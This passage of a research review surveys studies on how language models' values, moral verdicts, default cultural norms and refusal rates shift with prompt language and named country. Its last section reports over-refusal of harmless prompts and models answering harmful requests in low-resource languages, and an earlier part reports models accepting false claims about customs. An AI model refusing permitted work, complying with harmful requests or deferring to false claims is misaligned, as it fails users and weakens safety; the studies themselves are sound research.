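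### Translating answers and masking names

Researchers can check a translated prompt by translating it back into the original language. They can also check the answers by removing the features that reveal which language was used and examining what remains.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, had 12 models write stories and news reports about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. An automated tool picked out culturally specific items, such as the Latin Quarter, the Moon Festival or a dish called Eight Treasure Duck. A Claude model then rated how relevant each item was to the cultures linked with the three languages. For every language, in both stories and news reports, the items scored highest for the culture linked with the prompt's language. On its own, this result suggests that the models adapt to culture.

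Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which language an item came from. They tested it on the original items, on English translations, and on translations in which a neutral marker replaced names of people, places and institutions.

| Version of the item | Accuracy in guessing the source language |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
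| Guessing at random | 33.3% |

The first figure means little because the classifier can identify the language from Chinese characters alone. The drop after translation shows how much of its success came from the wording, and the further drop after masking shows how much came from names. About a third of the original advantage over guessing remained after both steps.

Neither step separates culture from wording perfectly. A name can be part of the culture, so masking "Latin Quarter" removes some information about Paris along with a superficial clue. Translation can leave traces, such as odd phrasing, that show the source language but nothing about how people live. The items came from only 6.6 per cent of the stories and reports, and most concern food, places or festivals, which reveal little about values.

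Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, put 20 advice questions with no cultural content to five open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, then translated all the answers into English. A second model sorted the answers into six cultures, and most went to the culture linked with the language of the prompt. Jain and Chopra did not mask names, so a mention of rupees could have been enough to determine how an otherwise identical answer was sorted. Each of the six cultures also corresponded to one of the six languages, which may have made the second model more likely to match them.

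Jain and Chopra also found that a judge model rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower in quality than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To test whether the judge was biased against Hindi text, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. Some of what looks like a change of values between languages may therefore be a drop in the quality of the advice.

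### Moral judgements in six languages

Quality and values are also hard to tell apart in moral judgements. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, updated 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models of 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models read about an action, reasoned step by step and decided whether it was permissible. The score, weighted F1, measures how well their verdicts match those of human judges, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

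Two sets of dilemmas came with judgements from English speakers, and the models unsurprisingly matched these best in English. On a third set, judged by Chinese speakers, they did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. UniMoral is the most informative set because speakers of each language gave their own judgements, so translation from English cannot explain an English advantage. The models still scored highest in English, at 0.75, followed by Spanish at 0.63, Chinese at 0.62, Russian at 0.57, Arabic at 0.47 and Hindi at 0.32.

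The score of 0.32 in Hindi looks more like a failure to do the task than evidence that the models apply English-speaking morality to everyone. A model that always gave the same verdict would score about 0.33 on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer. The people judging the Hindi dilemmas may also have agreed with one another less often than those judging the English ones, which would lower the score that even a good model could reach.

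The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues analysed explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score, and had a Llama model rate how much each one drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism (judging actions by their consequences) had the largest share in every language except Hindi, where deontology (judging actions by duties and rules) came first. The explanations also went through similar stages, usually naming the problem and then applying a principle. An expert who checked 40 of them, half in English and half in Hindi, mostly agreed with the Llama model's ratings.

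A model's verdicts can differ between languages even when its reasoning is similar. It may weigh consequences in both languages, for example, but reach opposite conclusions because it misinterprets the situation in one or predicts a different outcome. The explanation it gives may also have had little to do with how it reached its verdict. Some of the similarity may come from the instructions, since the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in all six languages.

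Farid and colleagues tested whether the models had absorbed each community's morality by comparing the models' choices with the values of the people who judged the dilemmas. They used questionnaires that measure how much people care about such things as fairness, loyalty and authority. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values significantly predicted the models' choices. Concern for preventing harm, the value one would most expect to be universal, did not predict them in any of the six languages.

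Farid and colleagues also tried to trace the reasoning to its sources. They used OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public, and OLMoTrace, a tool that searches that data for passages matching a model's output word for word. Only about 3 per cent of the words in the model's English answers came from matching passages, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Right and wrong verdicts overlapped with the training data by almost the same amount, so the model apparently did not reach the right verdicts by copying them.

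Most of the matching documents were in the language of the answer: 97 per cent for English, 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish, with higher shares for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. For English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most also came from the corresponding part of the world. Farid and colleagues conclude that similar reasoning can come from quite different local texts. However, the method makes part of this result almost inevitable, because a search for exact Hindi phrases will mostly find Hindi documents. It cannot detect a moral idea that the model learned from English text and expressed in Hindi. The researchers acknowledge that a match does not show that a document caused a judgement, and that OLMo-2 is mainly an English model.

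### One set of values or many

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) test whether a multilingual model behaves like a "polyglot" that gives the same answer in every language, or a "multitude" of single-language models, each with its own values. They used 24 questions in eight European languages from the European Values Study, a survey that already had careful human translations.

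Models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order, which could be mistaken for an effect of language. Labat and colleagues therefore tried all 120 orders of the five options, labelled with letters and with numbers, and with three different endings to the prompt. This gave 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. On a first set of ten questions, only seven of more than thirty models gave their most common answer over 40 per cent of the time, where picking at random would give 20 per cent. They then put all 24 questions to those seven models.

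To measure the effect of language, they used mutual information:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the entropy of the responses, which measures in bits how uncertain the model's answer is when the prompt's language is unknown. H(R | L) is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. If a model always agreed with a statement in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, H(R) would be 1 bit and H(R | L) would be 0, so language would account for the full bit. If it gave the same mixture of answers in every language, H(R) − H(R | L) would be 0.

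When answers were sorted into agree, neutral and disagree, knowing the prompt's language reduced uncertainty about the answer by 0.19 to 0.35 bits on average, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two most consistent models, this was about a third of the uncertainty. The effect was largest, at 0.56 bits, on whether people need a job to develop their talents. It was also large on whether work should come before leisure and whether adults have a duty to care for their ailing parents. It was smallest, at 0.12 bits, on whether employers should prefer men when jobs are scarce, which all seven models rejected in all eight languages. The models were almost as uniform in accepting same-sex parents and taxes to prevent pollution.

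The same model can give consistent answers across languages about sex discrimination but different answers about work. Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have made the models' positions on discrimination and the environment the same in every language, without affecting their positions on work and family duties. Another possible explanation is that texts in the eight languages studied agree more about discrimination than about leisure. Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, question by question, would help to decide between these explanations.

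The journalist Kelsey Piper found a similar consistency over a wider range of languages. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), Piper paid translators to put 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times per language. In every language, the chatbots strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. They told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault, and ChatGPT urged a parent who disapproved of a gay son to reconsider. Piper describes the chatbots as secular Western liberals whatever the language.

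More open-ended questions produced some differences. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT listed good manners and hard work in Chinese, but tolerance and perseverance in English. DeepSeek's answers in Chinese consistently put tolerance first, which makes it harder to attribute ChatGPT's difference to Chinese culture. Piper ran each question three times, so could detect only large differences, and warns against explaining random variation as culture.

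Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a chat window, reasoned in English before replying in another language. If other models do the same, that would help explain why their answers are so uniform. This explanation is tentative because Piper collected most of the answers through a programming interface and could not see ChatGPT's reasoning.

Newer models still change their answers on some subjects with the language of the prompt. In a small test from March 2026, two sizes of GPT-5.4 and two Claude 4.6 models rated topics from 0 to 100 by how much they matter to society and how good they are for it. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower when the prompt was in Arabic, and religion scored higher. Ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech changed little with language. This split between stable and unstable topics resembles the one Labat and colleagues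 found, though a single number is a crude measure of a moral view.

### Whether the shifts follow speakers' values

Lower scores for abortion in Arabic might mean that models adapt to Arabic speakers, but only if the shift matches the real difference in opinion in direction and approximate size. In a hypothetical case, people in one country rate the acceptability of divorce 9 out of 10, and people in another rate it 3. A model that answers 8 in the first country's language and 7 in the second's has shifted in the right direction, but by only a sixth of the difference between the countries.

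Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask how justifiable various actions are, from 1 for never to 10 for always. They used the surveys' own translations and asked each question ten times in each language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each, so Switzerland's score is about 70 per cent German, 25 per cent French and 5 per cent Italian.

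The model's answers varied with language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues then measured how far apart any two countries were, using the root mean square difference over the questions:

d = √( (1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)² )

where a_i and b_i are the two countries' scores on question i and n is the number of questions. If the model followed its users' opinions, the distances between its answers would resemble the distances between the populations. Instead, rich Western countries were generally closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. The effect depended on the subject.

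| Subject | What people answered | What GPT-4o-mini answered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar acts | Low acceptance in many countries, with some variation | Near-total condemnation in almost every country |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Very different answers, with more acceptance in rich Western countries | Answers within the Western range in all languages |
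| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Very different answers, even among Western countries | No strong distortion along cultural lines |
| Political violence | Low acceptance everywhere | Widely spread answers, many of them near the middle of the scale |

The results on personal morality and political violence are hard to reconcile with cultural adaptation. The model's answers on abortion and divorce barely moved away from Western opinion, although these are the topics where populations disagree most clearly along cultural lines. Changing the language considerably changed its answers on political violence, even though populations agree on that topic. Vicario and colleagues think the phrase "political violence" may suggest different degrees of violence in different languages, in which case the variation comes from wording.

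GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The model also receives the same Spanish questions for Spain, Mexico and Argentina, so it gives all three nearly the same score. Even a perfectly adaptive model could not match three different publics from language alone. Still, the result agrees with the survey behind Community Alignment, in which models differed from one another much less than people did.

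### Whether values ought to change with language

Piper does not consider the chatbots' uniformity a fault. Piper thinks a chatbot is right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, and does not want people who would prefer a sexist model to have one. Piper also wants people around the world to consult models that describe the same reality. Other researchers treat this uniformity as a Western bias that developers should correct.

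The case for adapting a model's replies to the language of the prompt is strongest for local norms. A Hindi speaker may find the bluntness of an English reply rude, and a model that softens its tone is following a conversational convention. But people who defend equal schooling for girls generally believe that it should hold everywhere, including where most people disagree. To them, it is a norm the model is meant to keep, so a model that dropped it in some languages would be failing.

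Abortion and divorce are harder cases, because people disagree about whether any single answer should hold across societies. But even if models should respect local opinion on these subjects, there is reason not to infer that opinion from the language of the prompt. The more than twenty Arabic-speaking countries have different laws and customs, and many Arabic speakers live elsewhere. Average opinion is also weak evidence of what an individual user thinks. A woman in Cairo who asks in Arabic about leaving her husband may need to know Egyptian law and how her family is likely to react, and it would not help her if the model disapproved of divorce because a survey suggests her neighbours do.

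Anthropic's example of feedback on a business plan raises the same issue on a less charged topic. Feedback may appropriately be gentler in Hindi than in Russian, but both users need to know if the plan is going to lose money. The four axes measure which values a reply expressed, so they cannot show whether the user who wrote in Hindi learned that the plan would lose money.

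## Which countries' norms models fall back on

People who ask a chatbot for advice often don't say where they live. A host who asks what to do with a wrapped birthday present may not mention that the party is in Jakarta, where people usually open presents later. The model has to answer anyway, and its advice will fit some countries better than others. The model's cultural default is the society its advice fits best. Defaults matter most to people who don't share them, because they have to explain their customs to get advice that fits.

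### Finding the default

One way to identify a model's default norms is to ask it survey questions without naming a country, then find the population whose answers are closest. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five GPT models this way in English, using ten questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

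Another way to find which country's norms a model falls back on is to compare its answers when no country is named with its answers for named countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models rate the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party, once with no society named and once for each of 90 societies. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratings with no society named were closest to those for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to those for Australia, with the United States second.

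The two methods can disagree. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the same ratings with survey answers from people in the 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th for closeness, depending on the model. The models seem to fall back on a picture of America that is not especially close to what the surveyed Americans thought. However, most people in the survey were students, so the survey is also an imperfect measure of American norms.

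### Choosing the right answer and giving it

An answer to a survey question doesn't show what a model will recommend when someone asks for help. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition of norms and advice separately with a benchmark called CultureLens. It has 9,261 situations from 75 countries, each built around a norm in the *Cultural Atlas*. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a present. In one format, the model chooses between opening it right away and setting it aside, and in the other it writes advice in its own words. Two other models judge whether the written advice matches the documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86 per cent of the time.

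The researchers tested three open-weight models in English. They measured how often each model's answers matched the norm for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, then subtracted the rate for the other 70 countries. The table gives this difference, the Anglophone gap, in percentage points.

| Type of answer and prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
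|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, no country named | 21.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Two options, no country named | 7.9 | −1.4 | 11.2 |
| Free answer, country and true local norm stated | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Naming the country without stating the norm cut the gap in free answers to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The models can therefore follow other countries' norms, but users there have to supply information that Anglophone users can leave out.

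The gap was smaller in multiple choice because one of the two options always describes the local custom, which the model might not have suggested unprompted. When the prompt named the country, the models picked the documented behaviour 76 to 87 per cent of the time but recommended it in only 58 to 75 per cent of their open-ended answers. Even in situations where a model had picked the right option, its open-ended advice matched the norm only 65 to 81 per cent of the time. A benchmark that relies on multiple choice will therefore make a model look better adapted to local norms than it is when users ask it for advice.

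Some of this difference comes from the format. Even with no country named, the models picked the documented option 70 to 78 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, so the right option must often be easy to spot. Many of the free answers that fell short left the behaviour out or offered it as one possibility among several, rather than contradicting the local norm.

The choice of source may also exaggerate the gap. The Australian broadcaster SBS hosts the *Cultural Atlas*, and if its profiles focus on customs that would surprise Australians, other countries will look further from the default than they are. Arif and colleagues also measured how much naming a country in the prompt changed each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This measurement depends less on how the Atlas describes each country. In all three models, naming the United States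 changed the activations least. The more a country's name changed them, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

### False claims about local customs

Users and web pages sometimes get customs wrong, so Arif and colleagues also added a false norm to the prompt, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving" for Indonesia. The share of free-form answers that matched the true norm fell to 17.6 per cent for Llama, 16.2 for Gemma and 42.9 for Qwen, lower than when the prompt named no country.

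The models still had the right answer but failed to weigh the false claim against what they had learned about the country. In Llama and Gemma, the researchers kept the false claim from reaching the rest of the network. On situations that the models had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised the share of correct answers from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent in Llama and from 17.6 to 85.7 per cent in Gemma.

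How the prompt presented the claim affected the models' advice more than whether the claim was true. When the prompt attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, the models gave the correct advice at most 7.5 per cent of the time. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, Llama gave the correct advice 43 per cent of the time, Gemma 60 per cent and Qwen 91 per cent. Llama and Gemma went along with false claims about ten percentage points more often when the prompt named the country, perhaps because this made the claim sound more specific.

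The models resisted false claims about Anglophone norms 8.0 to 16.6 points more often than false claims about other countries' norms. Greater accuracy on Anglophone norms may partly explain the gap, because models resisted more often for countries whose norms they already got right. Defaulting to Anglophone norms probably contributes too. A false claim about an American custom usually contradicts the model's default answer, while a false claim about an Indonesian custom may match it. For example, the claim that gifts are opened immediately is wrong for Indonesia but fits many American parties.

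The default can also work against users who describe their customs accurately. When a prompt accurately described a norm from outside the Anglophone countries that differed from a model's usual advice, the models followed the norm in 61 to 67 per cent of cases if the prompt did not name the country, and in 88 to 92 per cent if it did.

### Societies that look too alike

All three models in CultureLens were small enough to run outside a large company, but frontier models also have trouble with differences between countries. Eriksson and colleagues had four models estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give a behaviour in a particular situation. The benchmark comes from a survey in which 25,422 people rated 15 behaviours, such as singing or using a mobile phone, in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

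To measure how large the models made the differences, the researchers took each scenario and calculated

compression = (standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies) / (standard deviation of the survey averages across societies)

A value of 1 means the model's ratings vary as much between societies as the survey's do. The average was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Removing sampling noise from the survey raised these figures only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so they aren't simply avoiding extreme numbers.

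The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. Their estimates for the average scenario correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33 across societies. They did best on kissing, flirting and swearing, and worst on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences when the behaviour might seem vulgar, which would give models more text to learn from.

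Errors were generally smaller for more developed societies. These societies also had more typical patterns of norms and larger differences between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, both of which make estimation easier. Once the researchers adjusted for these properties, most of the link with development disappeared, and in two models no significant link remained. The smaller errors therefore don't necessarily show that the models have learned rich countries' norms better.

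### What local languages add

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in the local language for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios. The prompt still named the society, so only the language changed.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
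| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages closed between 22 and 69 per cent of the gap in spread between the estimates and the survey averages, but improved correlations much less. In local languages, Claude's estimates varied almost as widely as the survey averages, but its ranking of the societies hardly improved.

A second experiment suggests why. The researchers prompted the models about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When GPT-5.4 rated all four societies in the same language, its compression averaged about 0.36, the same as in English. When it rated each society in that society's own language, the figure rose to 0.75. The extra spread therefore came from using different languages for different societies. If a model gives higher ratings in Chinese than in German whatever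 the society, prompting in local languages will separate its ratings of China and Germany whether or not their norms differ. With local languages, the estimates tracked the surveyed differences more closely in GPT-5.4 and Gemini but not in GPT-5 or Claude, and all the changes were within statistical noise.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each scenario, the researchers compared the difference between the two countries in the survey with the difference in the model's estimates. The slope relating the two would be 1 if the model recovered the surveyed differences in full and 0 if it recovered none. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. Noise in the survey would pull the slopes towards zero. There was no sign that using Arabic helped.

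The prompts in this test named the country, but many prompts from real users do not. For example, a question in standard Arabic about whether to laugh out loud at a restaurant does not show whether the user is in Algiers or Riyadh.

Country also predicts people's views only roughly. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as keeping one's shoes on in a host's home, and had people and models choose between them. In their five-country study, people agreed least when they judged situations from their own culture. Country changed the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for age or gender. The models chose personal preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and favoured custom more in much of Asia and the Middle East. Some of this regional difference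 may match real differences in how strictly people enforce customs, but it could also be a stereotype that leaves Asian users with less room to depart from tradition.

### Naming the country or writing in its language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) varied language and country separately. They put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country. They took 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that produces six scores for a country, such as how individualist it is. First-language speakers corrected the translations. They told the model in some prompts to reply as a human, without naming a country, and in others to reply as a person from the country.

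Both changes altered the models' answers to the WVS questions by roughly the same amount. The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and those of real people, averaged across countries, to show whether the answers changed in the right direction.

| Prompt | Hofstede scores | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country cue | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language with country cue | 0.28 | 0.38 |
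| English with country cue | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The country cue brought answers closer to public opinion, while changing the language mostly added variation unrelated to public opinion. With the same country cue, answers in English were closer to public opinion than answers in the local language.

The default is strong even when prompts are in Arabic. With no country cue, the models' answers to the WVS questions correlated at 0.26 with Egyptians' answers but at 0.69 with both Germans' and Americans'. English prompts with a cue for Egypt raised the correlation with Egyptians' answers to 0.48. However, the correlation with Iranians' answers was higher, at 0.67, so the cue seems to have produced a general picture of the Middle East. A country cue did not help with India, where the correlation was 0.25 for Hindi prompts without a cue and 0.20 for English prompts with one.

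The models in this study came from the United States, France and China, yet they all leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. So a developer's nationality doesn't determine a model's default on such questions. Translation may explain some of the variation between languages. For example, the official German version of a question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage.

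The finding that English works better than local languages may also be out of date. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran their tests in late 2024 and early 2025. With newer models, Eriksson and colleagues found a modest gain from local languages when the prompt named the society. The tasks also differed, and replying as an Egyptian may require different knowledge from estimating what Egyptians would say. In both studies, however, changing the language helped too little or too unreliably to be a good substitute for naming the country.

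### Language and country in personal advice

A user who writes "I am from Egypt" gives the model a hint it can use or ignore, whereas a prompt to reply as an Egyptian tells it to imitate someone. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested such hints with ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the dilemmas in English or the user's native language, with or without a stated country. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

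Comparing native-language and English prompts that state the same country isolates the effect of language. Claude's advice was 0.144 points more collectivist in the native language (p = 0.017), and Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's difference was not significant. After correcting for testing three models, Gemini's result would not be significant and Claude's would be borderline. The judges may also have scored the same advice differently in Hindi and English.

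Stating the country in an English prompt seemed to have a larger effect in all three models, shifting advice towards collectivism by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. This comparison is less reliable, because its baseline is only ten answers per model, all to English prompts that named no country. For Claude, the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.35 to 0.13, which includes zero. The judges were also told which country each user came from, and for the baseline answers this was the United States. If they expected advice for Indians to be collectivist, they could have scored it that way even if the model had not changed its advice.

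Jeripity Venkata's best-known result is that the advice was more individualist than local opinion, by 0.76 points on average and 1.85 points for Nigeria. This result depends on an apparently faulty conversion of World Values Survey data. Some countries' average opinion comes out at exactly 1 or 5, which on a properly converted scale would mean that everyone surveyed there gave the same extreme answer. The paper also gives India's figure for the dilemma about a wife's career as 2.08 in the text but 1.00 in the table.

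The conversion also affects the claim that the models treat Japanese users as more collectivist than they are. Japan's local opinion is set at 5 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice could have scored as too individualist on those. The comparisons between languages and between stated countries don't use these figures.

### Claude's answers and national averages

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4 in English, five times each. The questions were chosen because countries disagree on them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the average answers from Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked 14th.

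Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10, while national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds.

But national averages combine people who disagree, and Claude answered like a single person with firm views. Plenty of Swedes would also answer 10 on homosexuality, and each of them would be outside the range of national averages. This is almost unavoidable on questions with only two possible answers. On the question of whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, the national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64 on a scale from 1 to 2, so either answer would fall outside that range. Eight of the 55 questions were neighbour questions like this one.

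Part of the finding holds. On income equality, Claude answered 2 out of 10, which is well below the national averages of 4.37 to 9.37 but not at the end of the scale. Claude also took the most permissive or tolerant position on many questions. A person who did so on all of those questions would be unusual, and comparing Claude with individual respondents would show how unusual.

Pourdavood then turned the questions into requests for advice. The question on homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay. Some requests opened with "I'm writing to you from", followed by the name of one of 12 countries. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 read each reply and scored the view it implied on the original survey scale. A person checked 40 of these scores and largely agreed with them.

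Naming the country hardly changed the advice. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, and the effect was not significant for any country. The coded position changed in only a quarter of the comparisons, and 60 per cent of those changes were towards the named country's opinion. Claude left the decision to the user's own values or culture in 3.5 per cent of replies. It gave a clear recommendation in 80 per cent of replies on gender and family.

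This conflicts less than it seems to with Jeripity Venkata's finding that Claude adapts, because the two studies only partly overlap. Pourdavood used only English prompts, so could not have detected a shift caused by language. Both studies tested English prompts that stated a country. Pourdavood found almost no effect from this, and Jeripity Venkata's estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The studies also measured different outcomes. Claude can give more attention to the father's traditional parents, and so score as more collectivist, while still advising him to support his son. Anthropic's study of conversations found Claude warmer in some languages than in others, which is also compatible with stable views.

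Claude's advice can stay stable across countries even if Claude can tell them apart. When Eriksson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for estimates for different societies, its answers varied by society, although it underestimated the differences. Advising the father of a gay son is a different task, since a model could know that most people in Egypt disapprove of homosexuality and still not treat their opinion as a reason for the father to reject his son.

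### Whether the constitution is the cause

Pourdavood attributes Claude's positions mainly to its constitution, a written set of principles that Anthropic uses to train it. One principle is to choose the least discriminatory response, and another is to choose the response that most supports freedom and equality. Applying such principles consistently would push answers to the end of a scale. Pourdavood suggests that learning from human ratings would instead pull a model towards the average rater.

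The study can't test this explanation, because it compared only Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.96, but the two share a developer and probably much of their training data, as well as a constitution. When Pourdavood removed the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), Claude refused 44 per cent of the questions instead of 15, but its views barely changed on the questions it answered. This suggests that the views come from training, but doesn't show which part. The principles Pourdavood cites date from 2022, and Anthropic may have used different ones for models released in 2025.

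Other companies' models lean in the same direction without Claude's constitution, including the five GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested and all ten models in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study. In the advice audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude differed in individualism by only 0.017 standard deviations. The faulty conversion doesn't affect that comparison, because both models were compared with the same figures for local opinion. The constitution is therefore not needed to explain why Claude resembles northern Europe more than Egypt.

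It could still explain why Claude's answers are so extreme, since none of those studies gave other companies' models Pourdavood's questions in the same form. But training on human judgements might have a similar effect if the raters had a modest liberal majority, because Liu and colleagues found that every training recipe they tried exaggerated the majority view in its data. Pourdavood also instructed Claude to select the option that best represented its view, which may encourage firm answers.

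Pourdavood acknowledges that the study can't separate the constitution's effect from that of the rest of training. Doing so would require training copies of one model on the same data with different constitutions. An earlier Anthropic experiment came close to this, using a constitution based on the views of about 1,000 Americans. The resulting model scored lower on several measures of bias than one trained on the company's own constitution, so the choice of principles can make a difference. But with only Americans consulted, the experiment can't show whether principles written in Nigeria or Indonesia would change what Claude tells the father of a gay son.

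## How refusal changes with language

A chatbot can wrongly answer a harmful request, such as one for a fake bank message, or wrongly refuse a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Either mistake is easy to avoid on its own, since a model that refused everything would never answer a harmful request. *PowerBench* (2026) notes in its review of earlier benchmarks that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. Researchers comparing a model's safety across languages therefore have to measure both mistakes.

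*Command A* (2025), the Canadian developer Cohere's report on its model of that name, does this for several languages. Annotators corrected the machine-translated prompts and made them sound natural. In Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic, no other model in the comparison beat Command A on one measure without doing worse on the other. Whether to refuse is a matter of intended norms, except on some political questions, where refusals can depend on the developer's country. Apart from those questions, both rates should be the same in every language.

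### Refusal by resource tier

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1 per cent of Common Crawl and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1 per cent. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, machine-translated from English. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

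| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

Refusal of harmful prompts fell by half from the top tier to the bottom. Refusal of harmless prompts rose about ninefold, though Aziz and colleagues describe it as low throughout. Much of that rise came from Yoruba, in which Qwen refused 43.5 per cent of harmful prompts and 39.8 per cent of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4 per cent of harmful prompts and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones. Qwen's refusals in these two languages barely depended on whether the prompt was harmful, which looks more like weak command of the language than a norm that failed to transfer.

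The share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse can also overstate how often it helps. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies and was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language ones as non-refusals. The models did not refuse 56 per cent of harmful prompts in low-resource languages, but some of those replies would have been useless to the person asking.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates these cases. It tested ten models on harmful requests in seven languages, gave them an optional tool, and examined the replies in which they didn't use it. Only 2.0 per cent of these replies were harmful. But in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 65.5 per cent of the replies in Lao and 54.1 per cent in Haitian Creole were refusals, partly because the models could not understand the request or answer in its language. Two models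 of about 30 billion parameters had no such failures. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, still answered between 1.7 and 24.5 per cent of harmful requests directly, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo.

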